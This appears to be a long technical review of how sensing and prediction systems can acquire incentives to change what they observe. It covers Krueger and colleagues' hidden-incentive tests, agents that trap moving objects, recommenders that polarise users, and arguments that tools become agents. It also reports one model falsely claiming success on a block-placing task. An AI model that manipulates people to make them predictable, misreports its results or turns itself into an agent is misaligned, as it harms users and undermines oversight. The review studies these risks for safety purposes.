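If the planner is explicit, an engineer can also test whether expected information changed its choice by removing the information term from the score. Suppose a push to the left scores 3 for progress and 1 for information, while a push to the right scores 2 and 3. The planner chooses right, by 5 to 4. Without the information term it would choose left, so the expected information changed the decision. But if the push to the left had scored 4 for information, the planner would have chosen it with or without that term, and the push would have had no single purpose to record in the log.

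Li and colleagues recommend that systems report what information was missing, why they chose an observation and whether the result changed the decision. These explanations, they say, should be tied to the system's actual perceptual state. Sripada and colleagues' system stores in memory a written reason for each action, but the model that writes these reasons doesn't always give a reliable account. When the robot had to place two blocks side by side in a box, the model sometimes stacked them and reported success.

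A more direct check is to restore the system's saved state from just before it pushed the cup, give the system the information it was supposedly looking for, and see whether it pushes the cup again. If it does, getting that information can't have been the only reason for the push.

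## Learners that change the world to make it easier to predict

The robots that emptied bins and pushed cups did so because their designers had given them grasping and pushing as actions. A learner may also learn to change what it observes when its designers wanted it only to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes small experiments that test when this happens.

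Krueger and colleagues' main example is a website that recommends articles. Its developers score it on how accurately it predicts which articles people will click. The score can rise because the predictions improve, or because the users become easier to predict, for instance if people with unusual tastes stop visiting. They use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change in a system's future inputs that its own outputs or actions cause. Such a shift can be desirable. For example, a system that warns drivers of collisions is meant to prevent the collisions it predicts.

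### Incentives that stay hidden

A learner has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour would raise its score. The training method may still be unable to respond to that incentive, so Krueger and colleagues also ask whether the learner would acquire the behaviour and whether it actually does.

| Incentive | Meaning | Example with a camera |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The behaviour would not raise the score | A model that crops stored photographs can't rearrange the scene |
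| Present but hidden | It would raise the score, but the learner would not acquire it above chance, even with unlimited capacity and training | Blocking a door pays off later, but training counts only the next picture |
| Revealed | The learner would acquire it, given enough capacity and training | Developers keep whichever controller scored best over a whole day |
| Pursued | The learner does it | The robot blocks the door |

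A learner may behave well only because its training method hides an incentive that its developers haven't noticed. Changing the method could then change the behaviour, even if the score stays the same.

Hiding an incentive doesn't forbid the behaviour, which may still occur by accident. It also doesn't give the learner a reason to keep things as they are. Krueger and colleagues often prefer this approach. They don't want a recommender to try to change people's opinions, but they also don't want it to try to preserve them, since people may change their minds for good reasons.

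When a learner doesn't pursue an incentive, it is hard to tell whether the incentive was hidden from it or the learner was too weak to exploit it. Krueger and colleagues therefore made their tasks so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive its training revealed. They call these tasks unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on software.

### A prediction that quietens the next step

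In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, at each step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers have mean zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is σ² when a switch, s, is set to 1, and zero when s is 0. The learner receives no inputs, so the best prediction for both is 0.

The catch is that s becomes 0 at the next step if the learner's prediction for y₂ is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. (The paper's introduction swaps the two targets, but its formal definition has them this way round.) If the learner predicts c for y₂, its expected squared error is

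E[(y₂ − c)²] = 1 + c².

A prediction just over 0.5 therefore raises the expected loss by about 0.25 compared with a prediction of 0. But it also makes y₁ exactly 0 at the next step, which lowers the expected loss there by σ². A learner that always predicts 0 for both has an expected loss of 1 + σ² per step. One that always predicts just over 0.5 for y₂ has an expected loss of about 1.25 per step after the first. The distorted prediction therefore gives a lower long-run loss if σ² is above 0.25. With σ² = 1, for example, it lowers the loss per step from 2 to about 1.25.

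A constant distortion needs a larger variance to reduce total loss over a short run than over a long one, because it adds loss at the first step but only starts removing it at the second. Over T steps it adds 0.25T and removes (T − 1)σ². With only two steps, σ² would have to exceed 0.5.

Plain gradient descent passed the test. When the learner makes a prediction, s is already set for that step, so the prediction for y₂ affects the current loss only through its own error. On average, each update pulls that prediction back towards 0. The update doesn't connect the prediction to the noise in y₁ one step later, so the incentive is present but hidden.

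Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their learned parameters, and then randomly adjusts every learner's settings. This is a form of meta-learning, in which an outer process learns how to run the learning process inside it.

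The outer process ranked the learners by their loss on the last step of the interval. A learner that had been predicting just over 0.5 for y₂ would have an expected loss of about 1.25 on that step, and one that had been predicting 0 would have a loss of 1 + σ². If random fluctuations had pushed a learner's prediction above 0.5, that learner could therefore rank near the top, and the outer process would copy it.

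Learners trained this way often failed the test when the population was large and the intervals were short. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner, and short intervals give the outer process more chances to copy it. The only new element was the selection among learners, each of which still used plain gradient descent on a squared-error loss.

### A game against one's past self

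The second test uses reinforcement learning. An agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always reduces the current reward by 0.5 and adds 1 to the next. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. Krueger and colleagues set the training to count only the immediate reward (a myopic objective), so the agent should defect. It fails the test if it mostly cooperates, because cooperation here represents giving up some reward now to make one's future situation more favourable.

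Agents trained with REINFORCE, the rule Mnih and colleagues used to train glimpses, almost always learned to defect. With population-based training added, they often learned to cooperate. This happened even when the outer process compared agents after every step, so scoring over a longer period can't be the only cause.

The other cause that Krueger and colleagues propose is that agents cooperating now probably cooperated last time too, so they tend to be in the better situation. If one agent in a group of cooperators switches to defecting, it first gets 0.5, the best reward in the group, so the outer process copies it. If it defects again, it gets −0.5, while agents that kept cooperating get 0. Defection therefore has trouble taking over the population.

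They tested the two causes separately. To isolate the effect of a longer interval, they used REINFORCE as the outer process and had it maximise the total reward over each interval. Agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step.

To isolate the correlation, they used Q-learning with no outer process. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. The agent chose at random 10% of the time and counted only immediate rewards. If each action followed defection and cooperation equally often, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, so the agent would learn to defect. But an agent that usually repeats its last action mostly defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0.

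Ten of 30 Q-learning runs failed the test. In those runs, both estimates hovered around −0.07 and the agent kept cooperating most of the time. This happened only when the agent was given one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and started as though it had just cooperated. Otherwise, it always learned to defect. So a short-sighted objective does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, although the exception for Q-learning is narrow.

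### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It trains several learners in an equal number of copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. If a learner sacrifices some of its score to improve its environment, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. The outer process ranks learners against one another, so the sacrifice lowers the learner's rank.

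In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of learners with no outer process. The main exception was a population of ten agents compared after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also prevented every failure in the Q-learning runs.

The remedy did not work in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Whenever the system put an article at the top of a user's page, that type of user became more interested in similar articles. How much the article interested users also affected how likely they were to return. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict the next click. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, and compared training with and without copying the most accurate ones every ten steps.

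Copying made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster, and made the interests change more overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience.

Some of this shift was built into the simulation and occurred without copying, so the relevant result is the difference between training with and without copying. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, copying produced more shift than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. The results also required roughly equal numbers of each type of user at the start, and an audience that changed faster than individual users' interests.

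Context swapping had little effect on the shift when combined with copying. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this case because the audiences grow apart over time. A recommender that moves to another copy then faces different users, so different predictions are correct. Robots that rotated among real buildings could have the same problem.

A recommender that learns by reinforcement over long periods needs no outer process to reveal the incentive. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) reports that a Q-learning recommender consistently learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations, so that later ones matching the views it had induced would succeed more often. Its objective, long-term engagement, directly rewarded this. Krueger and colleagues' result is more surprising because they set up their learners to ignore the future.

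### A robot in the doorway

The same incentive can arise for a mobile robot with a camera. Suppose the robot has to keep track of a person in an office and is penalized for uncertainty about where the person is. If it follows the person, the penalty is 1 unit per step, because the person keeps turning corners. If it instead drives to the doorway of the room the person is in and stops there, it first incurs a penalty of 3 units, because it loses sight of the person on the way. After that, the person can't leave the room, and the penalty falls to 0.2 units per step.

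| Steps | Total cost of following | Total cost of blocking the doorway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.8 |

Blocking the doorway has a lower total cost than following the person over four or more steps. A planner that looked three steps ahead and replanned after each step would keep following the person, while one that looked four steps ahead would block the door. A learner that looked ahead indefinitely and multiplied the cost by another factor of γ at each later step would block the door if γ exceeded 5/7, or about 0.71.

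A controller that minimizes only its next-step loss has no reason to drive to the doorway, since that step has a loss of 3 and following the person has a loss of 1. But if it stopped there for some other reason, it would stay, because staying has a loss of only 0.2. Suppose the developers tune such controllers by running many versions for 100 steps each and copying the one with the lowest average loss. A version that follows the person averages 1 per step, and one that ends up in the doorway averages about 0.23. The developers would copy the version that shuts people in, even though no controller had learned to look ahead.

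A learner trained on recordings, as EyeRobot's camera was, cannot change the recorded events to make them easier to predict. If a person in a recording walks through a door, they do so whichever frames or directions the learner selects.

The figures in this example are invented, and Krueger and colleagues' experiments involved number prediction, a simple game and simulated readers. Neither shows that deployed cameras block doorways or otherwise arrange what they record. A real robot might have no such incentive because its score doesn't depend on people keeping still, or the incentive might be much weaker than the penalty for a collision. The person could also ask the robot to move.

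### Agents that freeze what they watch

In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe the experiment closest to the doorway case. They trained simulated agents that could see only a small area around them. In one environment, a wall separated an empty room from a room full of moving particles. An agent could move around and "tag" a particle in view, which permanently stopped the particle. The agents received no reward for tagging. Rhinehart and colleagues varied only how the reward depended on what the agents saw or believed.

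Agents rewarded for unsurprising observations often went to the empty room and stayed there. Agents rewarded for information gain found the particles and watched them, but mostly left them moving. Agents rewarded for keeping their beliefs stable over time found the particles and stopped them.

The difference between the last two depends on what the entropy measures. Let qₜ be the agent's belief about the state of the world at time t. An agent can make each qₜ certain just by watching closely. The reward for stable beliefs is designed to lower the entropy of the average belief over T steps,

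q̄ = (1/T) Σₜ qₜ.

Suppose a person spends equal time in four rooms and a robot always knows which room the person is in. Each of the robot's beliefs has an entropy of 0, but the average belief gives each room a probability of 1/4, so its entropy is 2 bits. More watching can't reduce the entropy of the average belief, but it falls to 0 if the person can't leave one room.

In another environment, the agent saw a 3D room with a bouncing box through a simulated camera. One set of agents stopped the box by tagging it. Another set, whose reward combined stable beliefs with information gain, tended to trap the box near a wall without tagging it, so it kept bouncing between the agent and the wall. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that the remaining movement gave these agents some extra information.

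The doorway robot is penalized for its uncertainty at each step, which corresponds to a reward for certainty that the researchers also tried. In a shooting game, agents given this reward tended to shoot the monsters around them, but killed fewer than agents rewarded for stable beliefs. A robot rewarded for certainty would tolerate predictable movement, so it would have less reason to confine someone who kept to a timetable.

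A robot rewarded for information gain would have less reason to block the doorway. A person who keeps moving creates new uncertainty, and the robot would earn a reward each time it looked and reduced that uncertainty. In a blocked room, it would soon have little left to learn. But Rhinehart and colleagues note that an agent rewarded this way may cause chaotic events that it only partly understands. Their experiments were a poor test of this because the special actions in their environments stopped or removed things.

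Rhinehart and colleagues intended their agents to take control. They gave the agents a convenient way to freeze things and used a separate exploration policy so that the agents' model of the world would include objects out of view. Without such a model, an agent would have no uncertainty about a hidden particle and no reason to look for it. They also warn that agents rewarded for stable beliefs might learn to trap or destroy living things if deployed without safeguards.

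*SMiRL* (2019), which introduced the reward for unsurprising observations, explains that an agent in a stable environment can minimise surprise by doing nothing. If the environment keeps changing by itself, the agent has to act to reach a steady situation and keep acting to stay in it. A busy office is more like this second kind of environment, at least during working hours.

### Tracing an incentive through a diagram

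A developer can check for some of these incentives before training. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which show a system's decision, the variables in its environment and its score as points, with arrows from causes to effects.

A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, changing its decision would change the expected score even when the change could affect the score only through X, with everything else left as it would have been. In the doorway example, X is whether the person can leave the room. Shutting the person in would lower the robot's uncertainty even with its view held fixed, so the robot has this incentive.

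Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a directed path

decision → X → score.

If either part of the path is missing, the system can't use X to raise its score. The table applies this to a camera, where X is the state of the scene it observes.

| System | Can the choice change the scene? | Does the scene affect the score? | Incentive to control the scene? |
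|---|---|---|---|
| Model cropping a stored photograph | No | Yes | Impossible |
| Camera policy training on a recording | No | Yes | Impossible |
| Mobile robot scored on its uncertainty about a person | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Same robot, scored on a fixed prediction of how well it would track an undisturbed person | Yes | No | Impossible |

The last row adapts a redesign that Everitt and colleagues suggest for a recommender. The developers reward the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original tastes, rather than real clicks, so changing the user's opinions no longer raises the score. This works only if the model correctly predicts what the user would have done with those tastes. If its training data include the effects of earlier manipulation, some of the incentive to manipulate remains.

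"Possible" means only that some set of numbers consistent with the diagram would produce the incentive. The diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is, and drawing the diagram requires already knowing the causal structure. The criterion also doesn't cover side effects. The robot in the last row might still block the doorway for a good view, even though it gains nothing from trapping the person.

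A diagram should also include every score used to select or tune the system, as well as the loss that drives its ordinary updates. It is easy to leave one out. In Krueger and colleagues' supervised test, the prediction for y₂ affects the switch, and the switch affects the loss one step later. If the diagram's only score is the loss on the current step, the path from the prediction through the switch never reaches a score. With population-based training, the outer process selects learners by a later loss, so the path does reach one.

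Even a correct diagram shows what would benefit an optimal system, but not why a particular system acted as it did. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) therefore separates control incentives from intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy. For example, a robot's score might give it an incentive to block a doorway, but the robot might be standing there only because its wheels had jammed.

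### Acting to make a prediction come true

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, treats perception and action as two ways of reducing prediction error. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview by Filan, Kulveit uses a cup of tea as an example. Suppose a person's brain predicts that she will soon be holding the cup, but her hand is empty. She can reduce the error by dropping the prediction or by picking up the cup.

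The theory needs some predictions that don't change, which its proponents call fixed priors. Otherwise, a person who was getting cold would come to expect to be cold. A brain that always predicts a normal body temperature can reduce the error only by acting, such as by putting on a jacket. The doorway robot behaves roughly as Kulveit says a system without fixed priors would, exploring a little and otherwise trying to make its environment more predictable.

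Filan objects that a photograph of a hand holding the cup might satisfy the prediction just as well. Kulveit replies that a still picture rarely fits with everything else a person sees and feels, although people can feel that a rubber hand is their own when someone strokes it in time with the real one. The objection is more serious for a movable camera, because looking away is often the easiest way to avoid surprise. The agents that stayed in Rhinehart and colleagues' empty room avoided surprise in much the same way.

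Kulveit considers it fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists that brains predict their sensory inputs, but the extension of this idea to action is more disputed. He also describes the theory's mathematics as unfinished. The theory is therefore more useful for suggesting what a prediction-driven system might do than as evidence that it will do so.

In *Predictive Minds* (2023), Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov apply the theory to language models, which learn by predicting text. They argue that a model's outputs are already actions, since people publish them, follow plans that contain them and feed them into other software. Language models are unusual because the effects of their outputs mostly don't return to their training, or return slowly, since developers trained a new generation about once a year when the paper was written.

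They describe three ways the loop could close, each tighter than the one before. Text a model wrote could end up in its successor's training data. Developers could fine-tune the next version on users' conversations with the current one. Or a model could learn continuously from its own outputs and the replies. They predict that a tighter loop would make models more agent-like and lead them to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody intended it.

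Krueger and colleagues' supervised test gives some reason to doubt that a closed loop is enough. Its learner trained continuously on data that its earlier predictions had changed, the tightest of the three loops, but plain gradient descent didn't exploit this. The incentive to do so appeared once learners were selected by their later results. The test is weak evidence about language models because its learner had only two numbers to adjust and could not have represented a plan.

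A system that already searches for the prediction with the best expected score doesn't need to discover the incentive by chance. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers performative prediction, in which a forecast influences what it forecasts, as a prediction of inflation may influence inflation. Ordinary scoring rules reward honest probabilities when a forecast has no influence, but when it has some, they can reward pushing the outcome towards an extreme. Suppose a forecaster's average loss for an accurate forecast is the forecast's entropy. If an event has a 50% chance of happening, the forecaster loses 1 bit on average by saying so. If announcing 90% would make the chance 90%, the forecaster would be just as accurate but lose only about 0.47 bits.

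Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, also argue that the danger comes from how developers select predictors. A developer who chose among saved versions of a predictor by their error after deployment would tend to favour versions that steer the world. In their proposed design, each training run uses a fixed dataset, and nobody selects a predictor for the effects of its predictions. A later run's dataset may include observations made after deployment. They argue that training is then unlikely to produce a predictor that steers events towards serious harm. Their proof assumes that training doesn't favour such predictors by accident, and they haven't tested the design experimentally.

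For the robot in the office, the difference would depend on how its developers chose the next version. They could record a month of footage and test every candidate on it. All the candidates would then face the same footage, so even if an earlier robot had blocked the doorway that month, none would score better for blocking it again. If the developers instead let each candidate run the office for a week and kept the one with the least uncertainty, a candidate that shut people in could win.

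## Whether choosing what to sense makes a component an agent

A component that picks the next camera view compares actions by what each is likely to reveal, which is part of what an agent does. It is less clear whether its aim concerns the scene itself or only the picture it gets. People have argued over a broader version of this question since 2011, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI need not be an agent.

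### Advice and action

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern, quotes Karnofsky's proposal at length and argues against it. In the proposal, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then carries out A. A tool displays A with its likely results and some alternatives, and the user decides what to do. Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one but has no reason to trick the driver into taking it. He thought programmers could separate calculating A from carrying it out in most or all modern software, so they could nearly always build a tool instead of an agent.

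A viewpoint planner fits this description fairly well. Yildiz and Raja's planner, for example, could print its ten scored sequences of views for an operator instead of moving the arm. But Karnofsky's recipe takes the data set as given, and active sensing adds to it. If a tool only recommends the next picture, someone still has to take it, and the operator would have to approve a new recommendation after every picture.

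### Choice at every level

Gwern argues that tools of this kind will be less intelligent and less useful than agents. The "want" in his title is a figure of speech, meaning that people who try to improve a tool will keep finding reasons to let it make more choices.

He starts with attention, and argues that a network is already acting when it selects which parts of an input to process or decides how long to compute before it answers. A training program can also choose which stored examples to learn from, and a learner can request labels for the examples it would learn most from. At the furthest level, a system experiments in the world and observes the results. Reinforcement learning can make the choices at all these levels. Mnih and colleagues' network, which Gwern cites, used one reward to learn both where to look and how to move a paddle.

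Choosing what to examine can save a lot of work. Suppose a fixed camera has stored 1,024 frames of a shelf, a box disappears at some point and doesn't return, and the first frame without it is equally likely to be any of them. A program that checks the frames in order needs about 512 checks on average, while one that always checks the middle of the remaining range needs 10. Gwern cites a similar result for learning from labelled examples. On a simple problem, a learner that can choose which examples to have labelled needs on the order of log(1/ε) labels to reach an error rate of ε, rather than on the order of 1/ε.

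Another of his examples suggests that a little choice may be enough. If people join the shorter of two queues instead of one picked at random, the longest expected delay falls sharply. The further reduction from comparing three or more queues is much smaller.

### What the proof covers

Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. Let Π_T be the set of policies available to a tool, which can only answer, and Π_A the set available to an agent, which can answer and also act. An agent can choose not to act, so Π_A contains everything in Π_T. For any score V, it follows that

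max V(π) over Π_A ≥ max V(π) over Π_T.

He also assumes that the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting where actions don't help. Where they do help, he assumes it looks far enough ahead for the benefits to outweigh the losses from exploring.

The first assumption can fail in practice. Before any zoom training, the model that Helm and Gurevych tested did much worse with its zoom tool than without it, even though it could have ignored the tool. The inequality compares the best policy in each set, but developers have to use whatever policy their training produces.

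The proof also uses the same score, V, for both systems. If V counts correctly read labels but not broken cups, an agent following its best policy may read more labels and break more cups. A higher score would then be a poor reason to prefer the agent.

The proof doesn't show that the additional choices will be directed at the outside world. The program that searched the 1,024 frames gained a lot from choosing, though it couldn't affect the shelf. Gwern's example of acting in an environment is AlphaGo, a Go program that first learned to predict human moves and then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Its exploration changed only positions on a simulated board. A sensing component can benefit from changing a scene only if its actions affect the scene and the scene affects its score, as with the robot in the doorway.

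Gwern lists this danger as a separate argument. Citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he notes that an AI built to answer questions could make them easier by simplifying or controlling the world. This argument depends on how developers score the system.

The essay is more convincing about why developers would connect a component to the outside world. Cropping a photograph can't supply evidence that the photograph lacks, so a team that wants better answers has a good reason to add web search, a movable camera or an arm. Hong and colleagues did this when they extended the approach of DeepEyes, which could only crop. Developers who want better answers may therefore let a component affect the outside world, even if the component had no such aim before.

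Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents*, argues that a tool's own advice could lead to it becoming an agent. Suppose a user asks a very capable tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to turn it into an agent with that goal. This need not be explicit in the plan, which might involve copying the tool's software into an agent, or arranging for people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

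In the comments, one reader objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would have no reason to create an agent that kept going. Another replied that a tool can suggest a plan that would turn it into an agent, and then stop. The reply seems right, but the argument requires a tool that can propose almost anything, including changes to itself. A planner that ranks camera poses can't recommend that someone give it an arm, but a language model that writes plans for a robot could.

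### Dividing the work

An agent needs a goal, knowledge of its situation, and ways to plan and act, but these needn't all be in one part. On a ship, the captain can choose the destination while the navigator plots a course, the lookout reports what is ahead and the crew handle the ship. A sensing component is most like the lookout, who supplies knowledge without deciding where the ship goes. If the lookout could also order a turn to get a better view, the division would be less clear.

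Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced technology, argues for this kind of division in *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026. He thinks people expect capable AI to have goals of its own because every intelligent creature they know evolved. Evolution selects whole organisms that survive and reproduce, so animals' abilities serve those ends. Developers instead select parameters, designs and training methods that perform well on tasks, and they don't score a system on its own survival. Drexler expects such systems, by default, to apply their abilities when someone gives them a task.

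He proposes that some systems draft plans, others evaluate them and help people choose, others carry out specific tasks with limited authority and resources, and others check the results. For a robot, one program could list possible views and pushes, a second could reject any that might break something, and a third could control the arm.

Drexler claims only that arrangements like this can be both highly capable and steerable. He accepts that AI systems can pursue goals, and lists reinforcement learning through interaction with an environment as one way this may happen. Many active sensing systems learn in roughly that way, so his general expectation is limited reassurance about them.

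Gwern replies on economic grounds that such arrangements will lose to agents because people slow them down. If a person takes a fraction h of the time in each cycle, speeding up everything else can make the whole cycle at most 1/h times as fast. For example, if a robot takes ten seconds to plan and move, and an operator takes another ten to approve the action, even an infinitely fast robot would only double the speed of the work. People may also stop adding much to the result. Gwern says that in chess contests between human-computer teams, from around 2007, teams increasingly won by exploiting the humans' mistakes.

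This is a serious objection to asking a person to approve every picture. It is a weaker objection to dividing the software into parts, because a program that rejects dangerous pushes can run as fast as the planner. Drexler and Gwern are also partly answering different questions, since Drexler asks what people could build and Gwern asks what they will probably choose to build.

### Changing what an action does

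Dividing a system into parts doesn't settle whether any part, or the whole system, is an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test, in which agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it fails this test because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

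Their simplest example is a mouse on an icy square with one square to its left and another to its right. The mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it goes left. Now suppose the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. Trying to go right now gives it a 30% chance, so it should try to go left. If the mouse switches after it has had time to learn about the new ice, it was choosing by consequences.

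The result of the test depends on the time allowed for learning. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat alone fails. The thermostat together with the process that created it passes, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process counts as an agent, but the policy it produces generally doesn't once its parameters are fixed.

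The first case is a model that crops stored photographs. If engineers changed the software so that a request for the left side returned the right side, a model retrained with it would learn to request the opposite side. The model and its training together therefore choose crops based on what each request returns. But if the objects in the photographed room became easier to knock over, retraining on the same photographs would not change the model's requests, because cropping a photograph cannot knock over the objects.

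A robot that pushes a cup to read a label behind it is different. Suppose pushing left uncovers the label 80% of the time and pushing right 50% of the time, so the robot pushes left. Engineers then fix a strip to the table that lowers the success rate of pushing left to 20%. If the robot switches to pushing right after retraining, its choice depends on how the cup responds.

The cup may also contain coffee. Suppose pushing it left used to spill the coffee 1% of the time and now spills it 90% of the time, while the chances of uncovering the label stay the same. A robot scored only on reading the label would still push left.

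| System | What changes | Would the choice change after retraining? |
|---|---|---|
| Crop selector | Requests for the left return the right | Yes |
| Crop selector | Objects in the room become easier to knock over | No |
| Pushing robot | Pushing left uncovers the label less often | Yes |
| Pushing robot, scored only on the label | Pushing left spills the coffee more often | No |

By this test, agency is relative to particular variables. The crop selector, together with its training, acts as an agent towards the images it receives but not towards the room. The pushing robot acts as an agent towards the cup's position but not towards the coffee, although it can spill the coffee. Showing that a system isn't an agent towards something therefore doesn't show that the system can't damage it.

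Kenton and colleagues also test whether a system values a variable for its own sake or only as a means. They cut the link between the variable and its effects, then check whether the system still adapts. If a second camera already showed the label, the robot would have no reason to adapt its pushes to how the cup moves, since the cup's position mattered only because it hid the label.

An explicit planner can pass the main test without retraining. If engineers update its estimate of what pushing left will do, it recalculates the scores and pushes right. So a planner whose reasoning is easy to inspect can be more of an agent by this test than a learned policy that is hard to interpret.

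The method can identify a decision only if the engineers' model includes the variable the system is trying to affect, or something on the path to it. For example, a model that lists only camera angles and pictures can't reveal that the camera has learned to affect the person in front of it. The formal guarantees also require strong assumptions, including that agents choose optimally in every situation. The test is easiest to run in simulation, where engineers can change the effects of actions with little effort.

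*Discovering Agents* also gives a reason to be careful when dividing a system into parts that look harmless. In a common form of reinforcement learning called actor-critic, the critic predicts the reward each action would bring and is scored on its accuracy. The actor chooses the action the critic rates highest. If an engineer models only the critic as an agent, the analysis finds no incentive to influence the state of the world. Kenton and colleagues say this is wrong, because the actor and critic together select actions for their effects on the world and the resulting reward.

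A robot might have one component that only predicts how informative each push would be and another that always makes the push predicted to be most informative. Neither component seems to be trying to rearrange the scene, but together they move objects to see them. Drexler's division would prevent this only if some other part could block the push.

### A plan inside a network

Karnofsky's distinction depends on separating planning from acting, which is harder if a network has learned to plan for itself. Bush, Chung and colleagues found evidence of such learned planning in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). In their version, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

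The network had no planning program and no separate model of how the game works. It learned by reinforcement over 250 million moves and did three rounds of internal computation before each move.

Bush and colleagues first looked for information about future moves in the network's internal activity. They trained simple classifiers called linear probes to predict the direction from which the player would next enter each square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The probes did far better with the network's activity than with the board alone, which suggests that the network had computed much of this information itself.

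Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes often grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes changed when the original route was blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the network got 15 extra rounds of computation, and the predictions of its later moves became more accurate.

This could still have been a by-product with no influence on the moves. To check, Bush and colleagues changed the activity directly. If g is the activity at one square and w is the direction in that activity that a probe had learned to associate with, say, "never", they replaced g with

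g′ = g + w.

They built levels with a short route and a long route, and the network normally took the short one. They then added "never" to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the player solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the process with vectors from untrained probes. The table gives the percentage of interventions that succeeded at each of the network's three layers.

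| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect the player, trained probes | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Redirect the player, untrained probes | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Redirect a box, trained probes | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Redirect a box, untrained probes | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The results with untrained probes had standard deviations of up to 38 points, but the trained probes did better in every case. Each figure comes from 200 levels made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals, so the levels were less varied than 200 separately designed ones would be. During training, the plans also became readable around when the network began to benefit from extra thinking time.

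The experiment applies to sensing components only by analogy. A Sokoban player sees the whole board, so it has nothing to search for. Its designers rewarded it for moving boxes, so its plans show that it learned to do this task by looking ahead, not that it acquired a new goal. Bush and colleagues report similar evidence from a different type of network and from a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether networks generally learn to plan.

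The result does show that engineers can't rule out planning just because they didn't build a planner. A camera policy trained with reinforcement learning might also represent several future moves, especially if its reward depends on a long search. Karnofsky's proposal would be hard to apply to such a policy, because no separate step would produce a plan for an operator to approve. Probes could recover part of the plan, but only if researchers guessed correctly what to look for.

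### When looking and changing count as one thing

Some accounts of agents obscure the difference between looking at a scene and changing it. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat reasoning and acting as two ways to gain knowledge. Internal tools, such as reasoning, rearrange information the system already has, while external tools, such as web searches and robot movements, bring in new information or change the environment. They define an agent as a system that coordinates both kinds of tool to achieve a goal.

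They argue that a system should use external tools only when it can't reliably complete the task by reasoning alone. In a simple version of their rule, the system estimates its probability p of succeeding without external help, and uses a tool only if p is below a threshold α. This would prevent much unnecessary activity, and it addresses a weakness of rewards based only on correct answers, which let a system call tools it doesn't need.

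A crop doesn't fit clearly into either category. The program that makes it is outside the model, which suggests an external tool, but the crop may contain only information the model already had. More seriously, the external category includes both taking another picture and turning the box over. If a label names one of four equally likely depots, a robot that can't read it has a 25% chance of guessing correctly. That is below a threshold of 90%, so under the rule the robot should seek outside evidence, but the rule doesn't specify whether it should drive round the box or turn it over.

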